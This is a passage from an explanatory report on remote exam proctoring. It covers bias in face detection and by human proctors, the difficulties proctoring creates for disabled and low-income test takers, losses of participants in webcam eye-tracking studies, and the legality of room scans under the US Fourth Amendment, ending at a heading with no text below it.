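If $A$ covers the cheeks and $B$ the eyes, $h$ should be positive, because eyes are usually darker than the skin below them. The detector accepts a patch as a face if it passes a long series of such comparisons. When a camera under-exposes a dark face, the brightness values fall close to zero, so the differences shrink and random noise can hide them. Detectors usually adjust for low contrast, but they can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. Light from the front helps, while a bright window behind the student makes the problem worse because the camera darkens the whole picture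 to compensate.

Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* post about FairFace objects that the collection includes cartoons, children, photos of photos and people hiding their faces, and that none of the pictures came from a webcam. This is a good reason to doubt that the absolute rates apply to real exams. A product that failed to detect 40 percent of White students would have been unusable, so these pictures must be much harder than a normal exam video. The objection is less convincing as an explanation for the gap between groups. Poor pictures produce a gap only if they affect some groups more than others, and Proctorio has not shown that the images of Black people were worse.

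The company also denies that Satheesan tested its real detector. Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* post about OpenCV says the software contains both OpenCV's default models and Proctorio's own, which it trained on webcam images balanced by perceived gender, skin tone and age. The company dismisses tests like Satheesan's as based on outdated models or on decoy files planted in the extension, but concedes that the default models might be biased. Motherboard had earlier asked the company whether it had adapted OpenCV's models and got no answer.

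The test is therefore good evidence that OpenCV's models miss Black faces more often, but weaker evidence about what students experienced with Proctorio. Proctorio says it regularly measures its own models against the default ones, so it already has data that could help resolve this.

Proctorio has also commissioned outside reviews. The EDU Ledger's *Online Proctoring Companies Respond to Senators’ Equity Concerns* reports that Proctorio told US senators it had hired BABL AI, a consultancy, to work on its face detection. The company says its auditors found "no measurable bias" and that current and prospective customers can read the reports.

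After Proctorio refused to show the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws an audit, RTL ran its own test and found that the software detected Black faces significantly less well than others. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) quotes three academics who accepted the result, along with Proctorio's familiar objection that none of the images came from a webcam. RTL's test supports Satheesan's but has the same main weakness. The Louisville study avoids this weakness because its data came from students' own webcams during exams.

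### Could gaze estimates be less accurate for some groups?

Proctorio reportedly counts a missing face as looking away, so face detection errors can produce gaze flags. If the detector misses darker-skinned students' faces more often, those students will appear to look away more often, wherever they are looking.

The gaze estimate itself could be less accurate for some ethnic groups. The Chiasm experiment found no reliable link between gaze error and the brightness of the face. That is mildly reassuring, but brightness depends on lighting as well as skin tone, and the experiment included only people whose tracker worked well enough to calibrate. A proper test would compare errors between groups after calibration and also count the people whose faces or eyes the software never found.

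### Robin Pocornie and VU Amsterdam

The dispute over Proctorio led to a formal ruling in the Netherlands. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, took her exams at home in 2020–21 because of the pandemic. She said Proctorio regularly showed her the messages "face not found" or "room too dark", and that several times it shut her out during an exam and made her log in again. She ended up taking exams with a lamp shining in her face.

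Pocornie complained to her university, VU Amsterdam, which denied any discrimination. In 2022 the education minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the university said it had investigated her complaint with great care. With help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, Pocornie also took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints.

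Discrimination law often requires the person who complains to present enough facts to make discrimination a reasonable presumption. The other side then has to prove that it did not discriminate. In December 2022 the institute ruled that Pocornie had presented enough facts. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), she was the first person to do this in a case about an algorithm.

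The institute relied partly on the undisputed fact that the software had inconvenienced Pocornie on several occasions. It also relied on academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on people with dark skin. General research is ordinarily weak evidence about one person's exam, but Pocornie had no way to inspect the software, and the European Court of Justice allows people in that position to rely on more general data.

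The university offered little evidence at that stage. It cited an outside study that Proctorio had commissioned, which the institute could not read, and produced login data that did not properly compare Pocornie with other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that VU blamed an unstable internet connection. The institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

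VU then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors, and in October 2023 the institute ruled in VU's favour on the software. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) quotes the institute's conclusion that Pocornie had no more problems than other students. Her identity check took longer in one exam and she had to restart, but the institute attributed this to causes such as a poor connection or her glasses.

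According to Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie got into 14 of her 15 exams within a minute. Getting into the other took two minutes, and she told Proctorio's support staff in a chat at the time that her glasses were the problem. This is real evidence against her account, at least of getting into the exams.

However, login times can't show whether Pocornie needed extra light to log in. "I had to take my exams with a light in my face," she told Times Higher Education after the ruling. If she logged in quickly because she had learned to do this, the log would show no problem, even though White classmates could log in without a light.

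One student's log is also a poor way to detect a difference between groups. Suppose the software failed at 5 percent of logins for White students and 10 percent for Black students, and each login was independent. A Black student with 15 exams would still have a 55 percent chance of at most one failure, so her record would often look ordinary.

The institute ruled only on whether VU had discriminated against Pocornie, and it said that the ruling "does not rule out" discrimination by Proctorio or similar software in other situations. Her supporters thought it should have examined the software in general. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had analysed the professor's report at the Racism and Technology Center's request and argued that it did not prove the software fair (*Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023).

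The institute also did not blame VU for failing to check the software for bias before using it. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all*, the institute accepted that a university under pressure in a pandemic had relied on what Proctorio told it. A university would find it harder to justify that reliance now.

Pocornie won on a different point, because the institute found that VU's seven-month delay in handling her complaint amounted to racial discrimination. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised that she had felt unheard and promised to review its complaints procedure and reconsider whether it could run remote exams responsibly.

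### Human proctors and nationality

Burgess and colleagues recommended human checks as fairer than the face matching they tested, but people have biases too. In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) studied remote proctors who decide whether a test taker broke the rules, and therefore whether the score counts. The proctors combined AI signals with their own judgement of the test taker's behaviour.

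Proctors were less likely to report violations by people of a similar nationality to their own than violations by others. Age and gender had no apparent effect.

This is evidence of bias because the reporting rate depends on the proctor's nationality as well as the test taker's. Suppose proctors from country A report 5 percent of test takers from A and 4 percent from B, while proctors from B report 7 percent from A and 3 percent from B. Both groups report people from A more often, perhaps because more of them break the rules. But each group also reports its own compatriots less often than the other group does, and a difference in behaviour between test takers from A and B can't explain that unless the two groups of proctors saw different kinds of test takers.

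We can't tell from this pattern which proctors judged correctly. A proctor may be too lenient with test takers from her own country, or she may recognize a background voice as a radio advert when a foreign colleague thinks someone is dictating answers. Either way, a test taker's chance of being flagged depends on who reviews the recording. Assigning proctors at random would not protect people from countries that supply few proctors, because they would nearly always get a foreign one.

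Belzak and colleagues also found signs that decisions based on AI signals were less prone to this bias than decisions based on human judgement alone, though they caution that this finding needs more research. One plausible reason is that software applies the same rule to everyone, regardless of nationality. Proctors also have less room for interpretation when confirming that a second person entered the room than when deciding whether a test taker seems suspicious.

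Even if it holds up, a rule isn't fair just because it applies to everyone. Respondus Monitor presumably used the same detector for all the Louisville students, and it still produced very different numbers of flags. A proctor who trusted those flags might show less favouritism by nationality but more bias by skin tone.

Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, propose limiting the harm directly. Their method puts a ceiling on the false alarm rate in each group. For a ceiling $\alpha$, the condition for every group $g$ is

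$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{honest},\, g) \leq \alpha$$

The test company then looks for the detector that catches the most cheating within that limit. In the earlier example, with false alarm rates of 5 and 15 percent, a limit of 5 percent would rule out the software until somebody brought the second group's rate down to the limit.

Companies can check whether they are under the ceiling without knowing who is honest, because when few people cheat, a group's overall flag rate is close to the rate for its honest members. Staying under it is harder. A stricter threshold for everyone would let more cheaters through, while a separate threshold for darker-skinned students would require the software to classify each student's skin. A detector that finds all faces equally well would avoid that choice.

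## How do the checks treat disabled people, crowded homes and older computers?

No proctoring company or university appears to have published how often its software wrongly flags disabled test takers. The Louisville researchers could sort students by skin tone from a photo, but a photo seldom shows that someone has ADHD or a bowel condition. Most of the evidence is therefore testimony, legal argument and inference from how the checks work. An exam board can use it to judge which checks are likely to go wrong and for whom, but not how often.

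| Condition or need | Check likely to misfire | Accommodation | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nystagmus (involuntary eye movement) | Gaze, sometimes head position | Gaze and head flags off | Argument, one test taker's fear |
| Strabismus (misaligned eyes) | Gaze | Gaze flags off, or tracking of one eye | Inference |
| Low vision | Face partly out of picture, gaze | Position flags off, magnifier allowed | Inference |
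| Tics | Head movement, sound | Both flags off | Inference |
| ADHD | Movement, looking away | Those flags off, paper allowed | Argument; lawsuit over paper |
| Autism | Gaze, movement | Those flags off | Argument |
| Reading aloud | Sound | Sound flags off | One student's report |
| Screen reader | Blocked programs, sound | Compatible exam software, headphones | Lawsuits, a settlement |
| Care attendant | Second face, second voice | Attendant registered beforehand | Argument |
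| Frequent bathroom breaks | Missing face, rule on staying in view | Off-camera breaks | Testimony, lawsuit |

*Ableism And Disability Discrimination In New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) quotes Courtney Bergan, who took the LSAT with a remote proctor from ProctorU. Bergan had approval for breaks to use the restroom and take medication, but the proctor refused both, and Bergan clicked through the last section just to finish. Bergan also has an eye condition that causes uncontrolled movement, and suspects it will get a future test flagged. Much of the published material mixes events that happened, like the refusal, with fears, like the possible flag. A survey by the National Disabled Law Students Association about the 2020 online bar exams also collected concerns, so it can't provide an error rate.

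### Nystagmus, strabismus and low vision

Nystagmus causes trouble mainly in products that measure the eyes. Calibration depends on the eyes resting on each point, which eyes with nystagmus can't do. The movement can also be large enough to count as looking away. In the earlier example of a note taped beside a laptop, the note was 4.4 degrees from the edge of the screen, so a 5-degree swing while reading the last word on a line would reach past the note. Averaging the gaze estimates over about a second should cancel much of the swing.

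Software that tracks only head position won't detect the eye movements of nystagmus. But many people with the condition turn or tilt their heads to the angle that keeps their eyes steadiest, so the software could still flag them for most of the exam.

In people with strabismus, the two eyes point in different directions. If one eye looks at the question and the other turns 20 degrees outwards, a model that averages the two directions will be 10 degrees off. Calibration can correct a constant offset, but some people switch which eye they look with, which changes the offset.

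A student with low vision may sit very close to the screen. At 20 cm, the edge of a 31 cm screen is 38 degrees from the middle, compared with 14.5 degrees at the usual 60 cm. Software with a fixed cut-off of 16.7 degrees would count anything more than 6 cm from the middle, about three-fifths of the exam page, as off-screen. At that distance, part of the face may also fall outside the webcam picture.

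The closest evidence comes from Belopolsky and Perdreau, who found larger gaze errors in people whose eyes were less open, with a difference of about 1.6 cm between the narrowest and widest eyes in their sample. A drooping eyelid would presumably have a similar effect, but they did not report results for any eye condition.

Identity checks can also fail disabled people. Brown and colleagues warn that face matching may work poorly for people with facial differences or after facial surgery, and note that NIST's tests did not measure errors by disability. They also cite a study in which blind and low-vision people struggled to take usable selfies. According to an essay in Hybrid Pedagogy, holding an ID card still in front of the camera takes fine motor control. A person checking the card over video could solve most of these problems by talking the test taker through the process.

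### Movement, sound and other people

Human review of flags matters for candidates with tics. If YouTestMe registers the tics as head movement, they could push the candidate's credibility score below the institution's threshold, and the system would mark the session negative before anyone had watched it.

The Hybrid Pedagogy essay argues that eye tracking may flag autistic students and that proctoring software may flag students with ADHD for being restless. The second claim is easier to believe. Many autistic people make less eye contact with other people, but this doesn't show that they look away from exam questions more often than other students. The software is more likely to flag them for rocking or other repetitive movement.

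Reading aloud helps some people with dyslexia or attention problems follow a question, but in a microphone recording it is hard to distinguish from dictating the question to a friend. Mita, in a law journal article, cites a 2020 news report about a student who said the software had flagged her for reading aloud.

A screen reader, which speaks the text on the screen, poses a harder problem. Exam software blocks other programs because they could copy the questions or supply answers, but a screen reader has to read everything on the screen and speak to the candidate. The software therefore has to recognise specific assistive programs and allow them. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, makes a related argument about AI tools, which universities increasingly treat as a threat to integrity although many disabled students use them to learn.

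Vendors have made some progress on accessibility. Meazure Learning reported in *Measure Learning OLP Accessibility Update Jan 2023* (2023) that it had brought its equipment check into line with a standard set of web accessibility guidelines in March 2022 and planned to finish updating its scheduling pages in late 2023. According to the company's *Accessibility Statement*, test takers on two of its services can ask a live proctor for help while starting the exam, and an outside firm assessed the platform in August 2024. The company acknowledges that some features still only partly support accessibility.

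A care attendant may set off the second-person alert. Hutchinson and colleagues cite the concern that recordings of attendants or support animals could lead to false accusations. Registering the attendant in advance would tell the reviewer why there is a second face, but the reviewer might still have to judge whether the attendant was giving answers.

Accommodations like these help only people who ask for them. According to ABA Journal's *About 1 in 5 law students have a disability, new survey finds*, about 20 percent of American law students reported a disability in 2025, and 55 percent of them reported ADD or ADHD. On California's October 2020 bar exam, only 6.5 percent of candidates had disability accommodations. The two groups differ and many disabilities need no adjustment, but the gap suggests that plenty of disabled candidates are monitored under the default settings. The Hybrid Pedagogy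 essay proposes that instructors promise to ignore any "suspicious" behaviour that the syllabus doesn't describe. That would also protect students who have no diagnosis or don't want to disclose one.

### Three graduates who wanted to take the bar exam at home

In September 2020, three disabled law graduates sued to take California's bar exam remotely. The State Bar had granted their accommodations only for the in-person exam. According to ABA Journal's *No bathroom break allowed*, one had irritable bowel syndrome, one could not sit for long because of a spinal fluid leak, and one needed a paper exam because of ADHD. Remote candidates had to stay in view for a whole session, which could last three hours for someone with extra time.

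To keep the exam secure, the graduates proposed that a candidate could scan the bathroom at the start of the day, leave the laptop outside the door during a break, and use a second device to show the desk over Zoom. The State Bar replied that a webcam can't reliably show whether scratch paper is blank, and that no vendor could guarantee a new system in time.

In *Gordon v. State Bar of California*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused on September 30, 2020, to order the change. The court held that the remote rules were neutral because they applied to everyone, and that the in-person exam gave equal access because each candidate would have a private hotel room. It also found that introducing new procedures for roughly 100 people days before the exam would be an undue burden.

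The graduates argued that the rules fell more heavily on disabled people. The court responded that most in-person candidates were not disabled and that the State Bar had approved 70 percent of candidates with accommodations to take the exam remotely. Both statements are true, but they don't show whether disabled candidates were more likely than others to have to test in person.

| October 2020 candidates | Total | Due to test in person | Share |
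|---|---|---|---|
| With disability accommodations | 657 | 195 | 30% |
| Without | 9,386 | 248 | 2.6% |

Candidates with accommodations were therefore about 11 times as likely to test in person. The three disputed rules account for only part of the difference. The State Bar counted 79 people who needed paper questions, 17 who needed restroom breaks and 7 who needed scratch paper, so at least 92 of the 195 tested in person for other reasons, and some may have preferred to.

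The ruling depended heavily on timing. Courthouse News reports that Judge Laurel Beeler called the case "a moment in time" and said remote accommodations could be feasible in a few weeks. Washington, D.C., already allowed breaks during remote sessions. In Illinois, a disability rights group wrote on behalf of a candidate named Karp, whose disability makes her sensitive to light. She then got permission to take a paper exam alone in a hotel room with a proctor on Zoom. "Feasibility is sometimes used as a proxy for willpower," Karp told Law360. The arrangement works for one person, but organising it for 100 in a week would be much harder.

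Adding light is a common remedy for failed face detection, but it can also be a problem for people with light sensitivity. Brown and colleagues describe Kiana Caton, a Black law graduate who planned to shine a light on her face throughout the two-day exam, although it sometimes gave her a headache. The extra lamp could make the exam impossible for someone like Karp.

The software flagged more than a third of California's remote bar exam candidates. The State Bar had approved 462 people to take the exam remotely with accommodations. Comparing their flag rate with everyone else's would have given a figure for disabled test takers, though a rough one because the group mixes many conditions. No such comparison seems to have been published.

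### Disability law and tests for work

The ADA National Network's *Exams and Courses* explains that US federal disability rules in force since 2011 require exam results to reflect a person's ability and not their impairment. The rules cover tests for licences and professional credentials as well as education, and limit how much proof of disability a test company can demand. Cancelling a score because nystagmus triggered a gaze flag would seem to break the first requirement, but none of the cases here decided that question.

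Most of the disputes concern access to accommodations. Benjamin Kohn sued the California bar in July 2020, and the court denied him an early injunction in *Kohn v. State Bar of California*. In October 2024 an appeals court overturned a later dismissal and sent the case back, according to the Daily Journal's *Exam taker may sue State Bar over accommodations, 9th Circuit says* (2024). In Disability Rights Advocates' *Complainants v. State Bar of California*, the complainants ask the same bar to honour accommodations that candidates already had in law school or on standardised tests. The Department of Justice announced that the organisation behind the national physical therapy exam agreed to pay $295,000 to people who had to provide excessive paperwork or did not get accommodations.

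The clearest result for job seekers is an August 2024 settlement over California's insurance licensing exam, which the test company PSI runs. Three blind people and the National Federation of the Blind had challenged the exam. Blind applicants can now certify their own need for a screen reader without medical documents (Disability Rights Advocates, *Settlement Agreement Improves Accessibility for Blind Test-Takers*, 2024). PSI also agreed to develop online tests that work with screen readers, train its proctors, and offer blind candidates the same choice of appointments as everyone else. The case began in October 2021, so the first two applicants waited nearly three years for the agreement.

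That case concerned a licence and did not involve gaze tracking. For ordinary hiring tests, such as those HackerRank monitors, there seem to be no published figures on how many applicants fail a check because of a disability, a shared room or a bad camera. These failures would also be harder to notice than in a university, because a rejected applicant may never learn they were flagged, whereas a student accused of cheating usually gets a hearing.

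### A quiet room and a good connection

Remote proctoring requires a reliable computer, fast internet and a quiet place, as Truthout's *Surveillance Tech Is Wrongly Accusing Disabled Students of Cheating on Tests* points out. A student who shares a bedroom may trigger flags for a second face or voice without doing anything wrong. Parents have the same trouble, and the Hybrid Pedagogy essay argues that this affects women more because they breastfeed and do more of the childcare.

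The California figures give a rough idea of how many people lack the equipment. Most of the 248 candidates without accommodations who were due to test in person could not meet requirements such as a laptop with a webcam or reliable internet. They made up at most 2.6 percent of all candidates, but this was a group that had just finished law school. The share is probably higher among first-year college students or applicants for low-paid jobs.

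People who have the equipment can still run into technical problems. In a survey of nearly 500 people who took New York's online bar exam, more than 40 percent reported internet or software problems, according to Above the Law. The two legislators who ran the survey wanted to let graduates qualify without the exam, and people who had a bad experience were probably more likely to reply. But even if no one else had problems, those who reported them made up nearly 4 percent of the roughly 5,150 people who took the exam remotely.

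Public reviews describe similar faults. Of 363 reviews of proctoring browser extensions that Hutchinson and colleagues analysed, 112 (31 percent) mentioned technical difficulties. People are more likely to post a review when they have a complaint, so this isn't the failure rate. One reviewer said the software lost track of their face, ejected them and made them verify their identity again, which sometimes crashed the browser. Some people had to pay to retake a test after a technical error.

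An old computer can cause some of these faults. *WebQAmGaze* (2023), which describes a collection of webcam eye-tracking recordings, reports that the tracker needed a camera running at about 30 frames a second and enough processing power and memory. A slower machine analyses fewer frames and may miss the moments when the face is clearly visible. Uploading two hours of video at one megabit per second uses 900 megabytes, which is a lot for someone using a phone's data allowance. Respondus counts a dropped connection towards its priority score, so a weak signal can also move a student up the list for review.

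Nobody seems to have estimated what test takers spend to get a room to themselves. The California bar gave each in-person candidate a private hotel room, but a student at home has to arrange their own, perhaps by paying for childcare or asking flatmates to go out. In 2020, students at some institutions also paid the proctoring company about $25 per test, according to the Hybrid Pedagogy essay. A bookable campus room with a working computer would help with noise, camera and broadband problems, but not for students who live far away.

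### Who drops out of webcam research

Eye-tracking researchers have measured what exam companies have not, because they have to report how many participants they lose.

| Study | Setting | Loss or failure |
|---|---|---|
| *Webcam Eye Tracking* | People's own webcams | 31% failed calibration; 61% lost in total |
| *Examining Visual Attention to Tobacco Marketing Materials Among Young Adult Smokers* | People's own webcams | 59% began the task but did not finish |
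| Saxena and colleagues, cited by Belopolsky and Perdreau | Webcam video analysed later | 45% left out (53 of 118) |
| Belopolsky and Perdreau | People's own webcams | 9% missed the calibration target but stayed in |
| *The Feasibility of Using Virtual Reality and Eye Tracking in Research* | Older adults, wearable tracker | 23% untrackable; 17% partly usable |
| *Eye-Tracking and Borderline Personality Disorder* | Mostly laboratory trackers | 10–25% excluded in several studies |

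The totals combine participants lost for different reasons. In *Webcam Eye Tracking* (2022), 31 percent of participants could not pass the calibration, and 39 percent of the rest produced invalid data. In *Examining Visual Attention to Tobacco Marketing Materials Among Young Adult Smokers*, some of the 1,110 people who did not finish may have had no camera, a slow connection or a poor webcam, while others may have chosen not to turn the camera on. Unwillingness probably doesn't explain all of these losses, since only 7 percent had declined at the start, when they could do so without losing any pay.

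Belopolsky and Perdreau's 9 percent also underestimates how many people the tracker would fail for, because they turned away people on phones and tablets, and the session ended if the tracker did not start. To their credit, they kept people who calibrated badly, whom many researchers remove. The tutorial *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (2024) advises excluding people with inaccurate calibration and lists eye illness among the causes.

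*The Feasibility of Using Virtual Reality and Eye Tracking in Research* best describes who eye tracking excludes. The main obstacles were irregular pupils, cataracts and trifocal glasses with visible lines. Calibration worked for 92 percent of participants with Alzheimer's disease but only 68 percent of the comparison group. Any comparison would therefore be between nearly all the patients and about two-thirds of the others, probably those with better eyes. The review *Eye-Tracking and Borderline Personality Disorder* found substantial exclusions even with much better equipment than a webcam.

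If a study keeps a share $r$ of its participants, the average among those it keeps differs from the average for everyone by

$$(1-r)(\mu_{\text{kept}} - \mu_{\text{lost}})$$

where $\mu_{\text{kept}}$ and $\mu_{\text{lost}}$ are the averages for the people kept and lost. Suppose the smokers who finished the tobacco task looked at a health warning for one second longer than the others would have. With 59 percent missing, the study would overestimate the average viewing time by 0.59 seconds. *Webcam Eye Tracking* recommends recruiting about 150 percent more people to make up for losses. That restores the sample size but leaves the bias unchanged, because the same kinds of people drop out again.

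In *Online Eye Tracking for Aphasia*, a study of people with a language disorder that often follows a stroke, better lighting fixed every case in which the software failed to map the face. *The validation of online webcam-based eye-tracking* kept most of its participants and replicated three laboratory findings. Only 41 percent of its gaze estimates landed on the target after calibration, compared with 99 percent in the laboratory, but it found no link between calibration quality and the size of one of the effects. Poor calibration may therefore do little harm when a researcher only needs an average over many people, but an exam board has to judge each person individually.

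### Why some disabled people prefer remote exams

The three California graduates went to court to take a remotely proctored exam. They objected to particular rules and were willing to accept more surveillance than other candidates, including a camera scan of the bathroom. The State Bar had also approved 462 people with accommodations for the remote exam, and the standard software with extra time may have been enough for many of them.

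Test centres can exclude people too. In October 2020, NDRN (2020), an American disability rights network, described a candidate who tested positive for COVID-19 after sitting Colorado's bar exam in person. She had shared a room with twenty others for about 16 hours. The risk of infection made test centres inaccessible to people with weakened immune systems. Travel can be as serious an obstacle for people who tire quickly, depend on an attendant or can't drive. The LSAT kept some exceptions to in-person testing when it returned to test centres.

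In Hutchinson and colleagues' survey of 127 people who had taken a proctored exam, 53 percent preferred online exams to traditional ones, and many mentioned not having to travel. But the researchers recruited through an online platform, so they were unlikely to reach people without a decent connection. Someone who lives three hours from a test centre has much to gain from taking an exam at home, but may also have slow broadband. Software that stores the recording on the computer and uploads it overnight would suit that person better than a live proctor.

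## What does a room scan expose, and is it a search?

The disabled graduates in California offered to scan a bathroom so they could take a remote exam. Most test takers scan a bedroom or living room, and they do it because the software or a proctor tells them to.

### What the camera picks up

A proctor who asks for a scan is looking for notes, a second screen or another person, but the camera records everything else in view. A bedroom scan can show bank letters, medicine, a crucifix or prayer mat, or a mattress on the floor of a shared room. An instructor would learn none of this in an exam hall. Bloomberg Law's *Remote Testing 'Room Scans' Violate Fourth Amendment, Judge Says* (2022) reports one student's complaint that scans often forced people to film their laps and other parts of their bodies.

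How much text a viewer can read depends on the camera. If the picture is $N$ pixels wide and the camera's field of view is $\phi$, an object at distance $d$ gets

$$n = \frac{N}{2d\tan(\phi/2)}$$

pixels per unit of length. A webcam with 1,280 pixels across and a 70-degree view gives about 0.9 pixels per millimetre at a distance of one metre. Small letters in ordinary print are about 2 mm tall, so each would be about two pixels high, which is far too few to read. Centimetre-high letters on a medicine box would get about nine pixels and might be legible if the camera were still. But a full turn in 20 seconds moves the camera 18 degrees a second, and with an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, everything smears by about 11 pixels. A quick scan therefore mostly shows that there are papers and pill boxes in the room, without making them readable.

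Honorlock's newer desk photo covers less of the room than the old video did, but a phone photo is typically about three times as many pixels wide as a webcam frame and much less blurred. Unless Honorlock reduces the photo's resolution, papers left on the desk may be easier to read than they were in the video.

A live proctor, the instructor and anyone at the vendor or university with access to the recording can see a room scan. Gotham Gazette's *Surveillance and the City* mentions reports that proctors contacted people on social media after a surgery board's exam, and notes that ExamSoft's privacy policy allowed the company to share data with law enforcement. Permission to hand over a recording doesn't give the police a live feed, so the column overstates the policy by calling it a "warrantless wiretap". Still, few students would expect a picture of their bedroom to go to the police or to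 a proctor who might contact them on social media.

### People who never agreed to be filmed

A room scan can record people who haven't agreed to it, whereas the student can at least read the terms before accepting them. A flatmate asleep in the other bed may not know about the scan, and a sister who covers her hair outside the home may appear without her headscarf. The student can warn them only if she knows about the scan in time, and they would still have to find somewhere else to go.

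US courts give pupils less protection from searches at school than adults have elsewhere, partly because children are vulnerable and schools must keep order. In *Breaking the Fourth's Wall*, Hatfield (2023) argues that this exception should not extend to the pupil's home and family, and that schools violate the Constitution if they require video of private living space without proper notice. The exception depends on the school's responsibility for the child, so it seems unlikely to cover a parent who walks past the camera.

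### Ten seconds in a bedroom

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which includes public universities. In 2021 Amelia Ogletree, a chemistry student whom the court papers call Aaron, sued Cleveland State University in Ohio over a scan of her bedroom. Judge J. Philip Calabrese ruled for her in August 2022 and issued an amended opinion on December 20. Her lawyer said the ruling appeared to be the first of its kind in the US, according to Michigan Public's *Scanning students' rooms during remote tests is unconstitutional, judge rules* (2022). The ruling has since lost its legal force, but no other court seems to have examined room scans as closely.

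The parties did not dispute most of the facts in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the amended opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Most classes were remote during the spring semester at issue, and Ogletree said health problems affecting her immune system kept her off campus. In January she objected to a line in her chemistry syllabus that let proctors ask any student to show their surroundings. The professor removed the line three days later, but apparently nobody told the testing office.

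At 10:25 a.m. on February 17, that office emailed her that a proctor would check her surroundings at her 12:30 exam. Ogletree replied 15 minutes later that confidential tax forms were scattered around her work area and she did not have time to secure them. Her mother and two siblings were at home. The university required students to take the exam alone, and her bedroom was the only suitable room.

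Ogletree complied when the proctor asked for a scan, which took less than a minute and perhaps only ten seconds. The proctor testified that she saw no tax documents or medicines. An outside vendor kept the recording, with restricted access, and the university knew of no data breach. There is therefore little evidence that anyone learned anything private from this scan.

Other students taking a remote exam could also see the scans. According to The Cheat Sheet's *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on academic integrity that defends room scans, this happened because the university's own proctor was using Zoom. A person had asked for this scan, and no automatic flag was in dispute, although headlines such as *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring* gave a different impression.

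### Why the court called it a search

Under American law, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. Cleveland State argued that Ogletree's expectation was unreasonable because scans were standard in the industry and no other student had objected. The court answered that a routine practice can still intrude on a privacy interest that society recognises, especially in the home.

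The university also relied on three Supreme Court cases:

- In *California v. Ciraolo*, police had looked at marijuana plants from a plane, and the Supreme Court saw no violation because flights at that height were routine. Calabrese pointed out that the plants were in open view from the air, whereas a room scan shows what is behind walls.
- In *Kyllo v. United States*, police had measured the heat from a house with a thermal imager, and the Supreme Court called this a search because the public did not generally use such devices. Cleveland State inferred that a scan with an everyday webcam could not be a search. That doesn't follow, and owning a webcam does not let anyone look into a stranger's bedroom.
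- *City of Ontario v. Quon* concerned messages that government employees sent on their employer's equipment. Calabrese declined to extend it beyond employment.

Cleveland State's best argument came from *Wyman v. James* (1971), which asked whether a welfare recipient could refuse home visits from her caseworker and keep her benefits. The Supreme Court held that the visits were not searches because nobody forced her to accept them, refusing was not a crime, and the only consequence of refusing was that the aid stopped. Cleveland State argued that its scan was milder, since no official entered the home, Ogletree chose the room and pointed the camera, and losing credit for an exam is less serious than losing welfare.

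Calabrese replied that *Wyman* and the cases that followed it covered a narrow situation. Officials had made a benefit depend on a limited visit, with the recipient's consent, to check that the money was helping a child, and the condition applied to every recipient. Cleveland State's proctors and professors applied its policy unevenly, other students could see the scans, and it was unclear what would happen to a student who refused. He added that college is a privilege, not a benefit available to everyone by right.

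That last distinction is the weakest part of the opinion. If the government can require a home visit in exchange for money a family lives on, it isn't obvious why it can't require a ten-second scan for a chemistry exam that an adult chose to take. The uneven policy is a better reason to distinguish the case from *Wyman*, but a university could remove that difference by scanning everybody. Two federal appeals courts had considered themselves bound by *Wyman* when they approved home visits for welfare applicants, so another judge could well have accepted the university's argument.

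### Minimally intrusive, but still unreasonable

A search is lawful if it is reasonable. In a criminal investigation, a reasonable search usually requires a warrant, but courts make an exception when the government has "special needs" beyond law enforcement. Courts have used this exception to let public schools drug-test pupils without suspecting any particular child. Calabrese applied the four factors that courts weigh in such cases.

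| Factor | Points for Ogletree | Points for Cleveland State | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy interest | The scan showed a bedroom, and she was an adult | Enrolling at a university might slightly reduce privacy | Ogletree |
| Character of the intrusion | Short notice, few alternatives, an uneven policy, scans visible to other students | Under a minute, and she controlled the camera | Ogletree |
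| Government's interest | She agreed that it was legitimate | Universities need to prevent cheating | Cleveland State |
| Efficacy | Other safeguards existed, and many ways to cheat remained | Scans might deter cheating | Ogletree |

Calabrese called the scan "minimally intrusive" but still counted the second factor in Ogletree's favour, partly because under *Kyllo* the home is protected regardless of how much information the government obtains, and partly because of how the university had treated her. A student who valued privacy might normally choose a course with in-person exams, but Cleveland State let each professor decide whether to use scans, so students could not easily tell which courses used them. Ogletree had also seen the professor withdraw the policy and reasonably believed she would not have to scan her room.

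In *Plaintiff's motion for summary judgment*, Besser and Bolek questioned the effectiveness of room scans on Ogletree's behalf. They argued that Cleveland State already had software to block other programs, record students and detect suspicious movement. They added that a student could look at a phone or notes in another room, because the university did not require students to stay on camera. The university replied that these alternatives to scans would not detect or deter the same cheating and were sometimes unsuitable for disabled students.

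Apart from possible deterrence, however, the university offered little argument or evidence that scans worked. Calabrese held that a record of "sporadic and discretionary use" could not show that they were uniquely effective. That is a fair criticism of the university's case, but a professor's decision to skip the scan is weak evidence of whether scans work, because she may have set an open-book exam, where notes on the wall don't matter.

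The judge also suggested that a final project or paper might reduce the need for scans. The Cheat Sheet questions whether this would work in chemistry, where students sometimes have to show that they can find the right answer. The objection is reasonable, but it is a better argument for supervised exams in general than for scans.

### What became of the ruling

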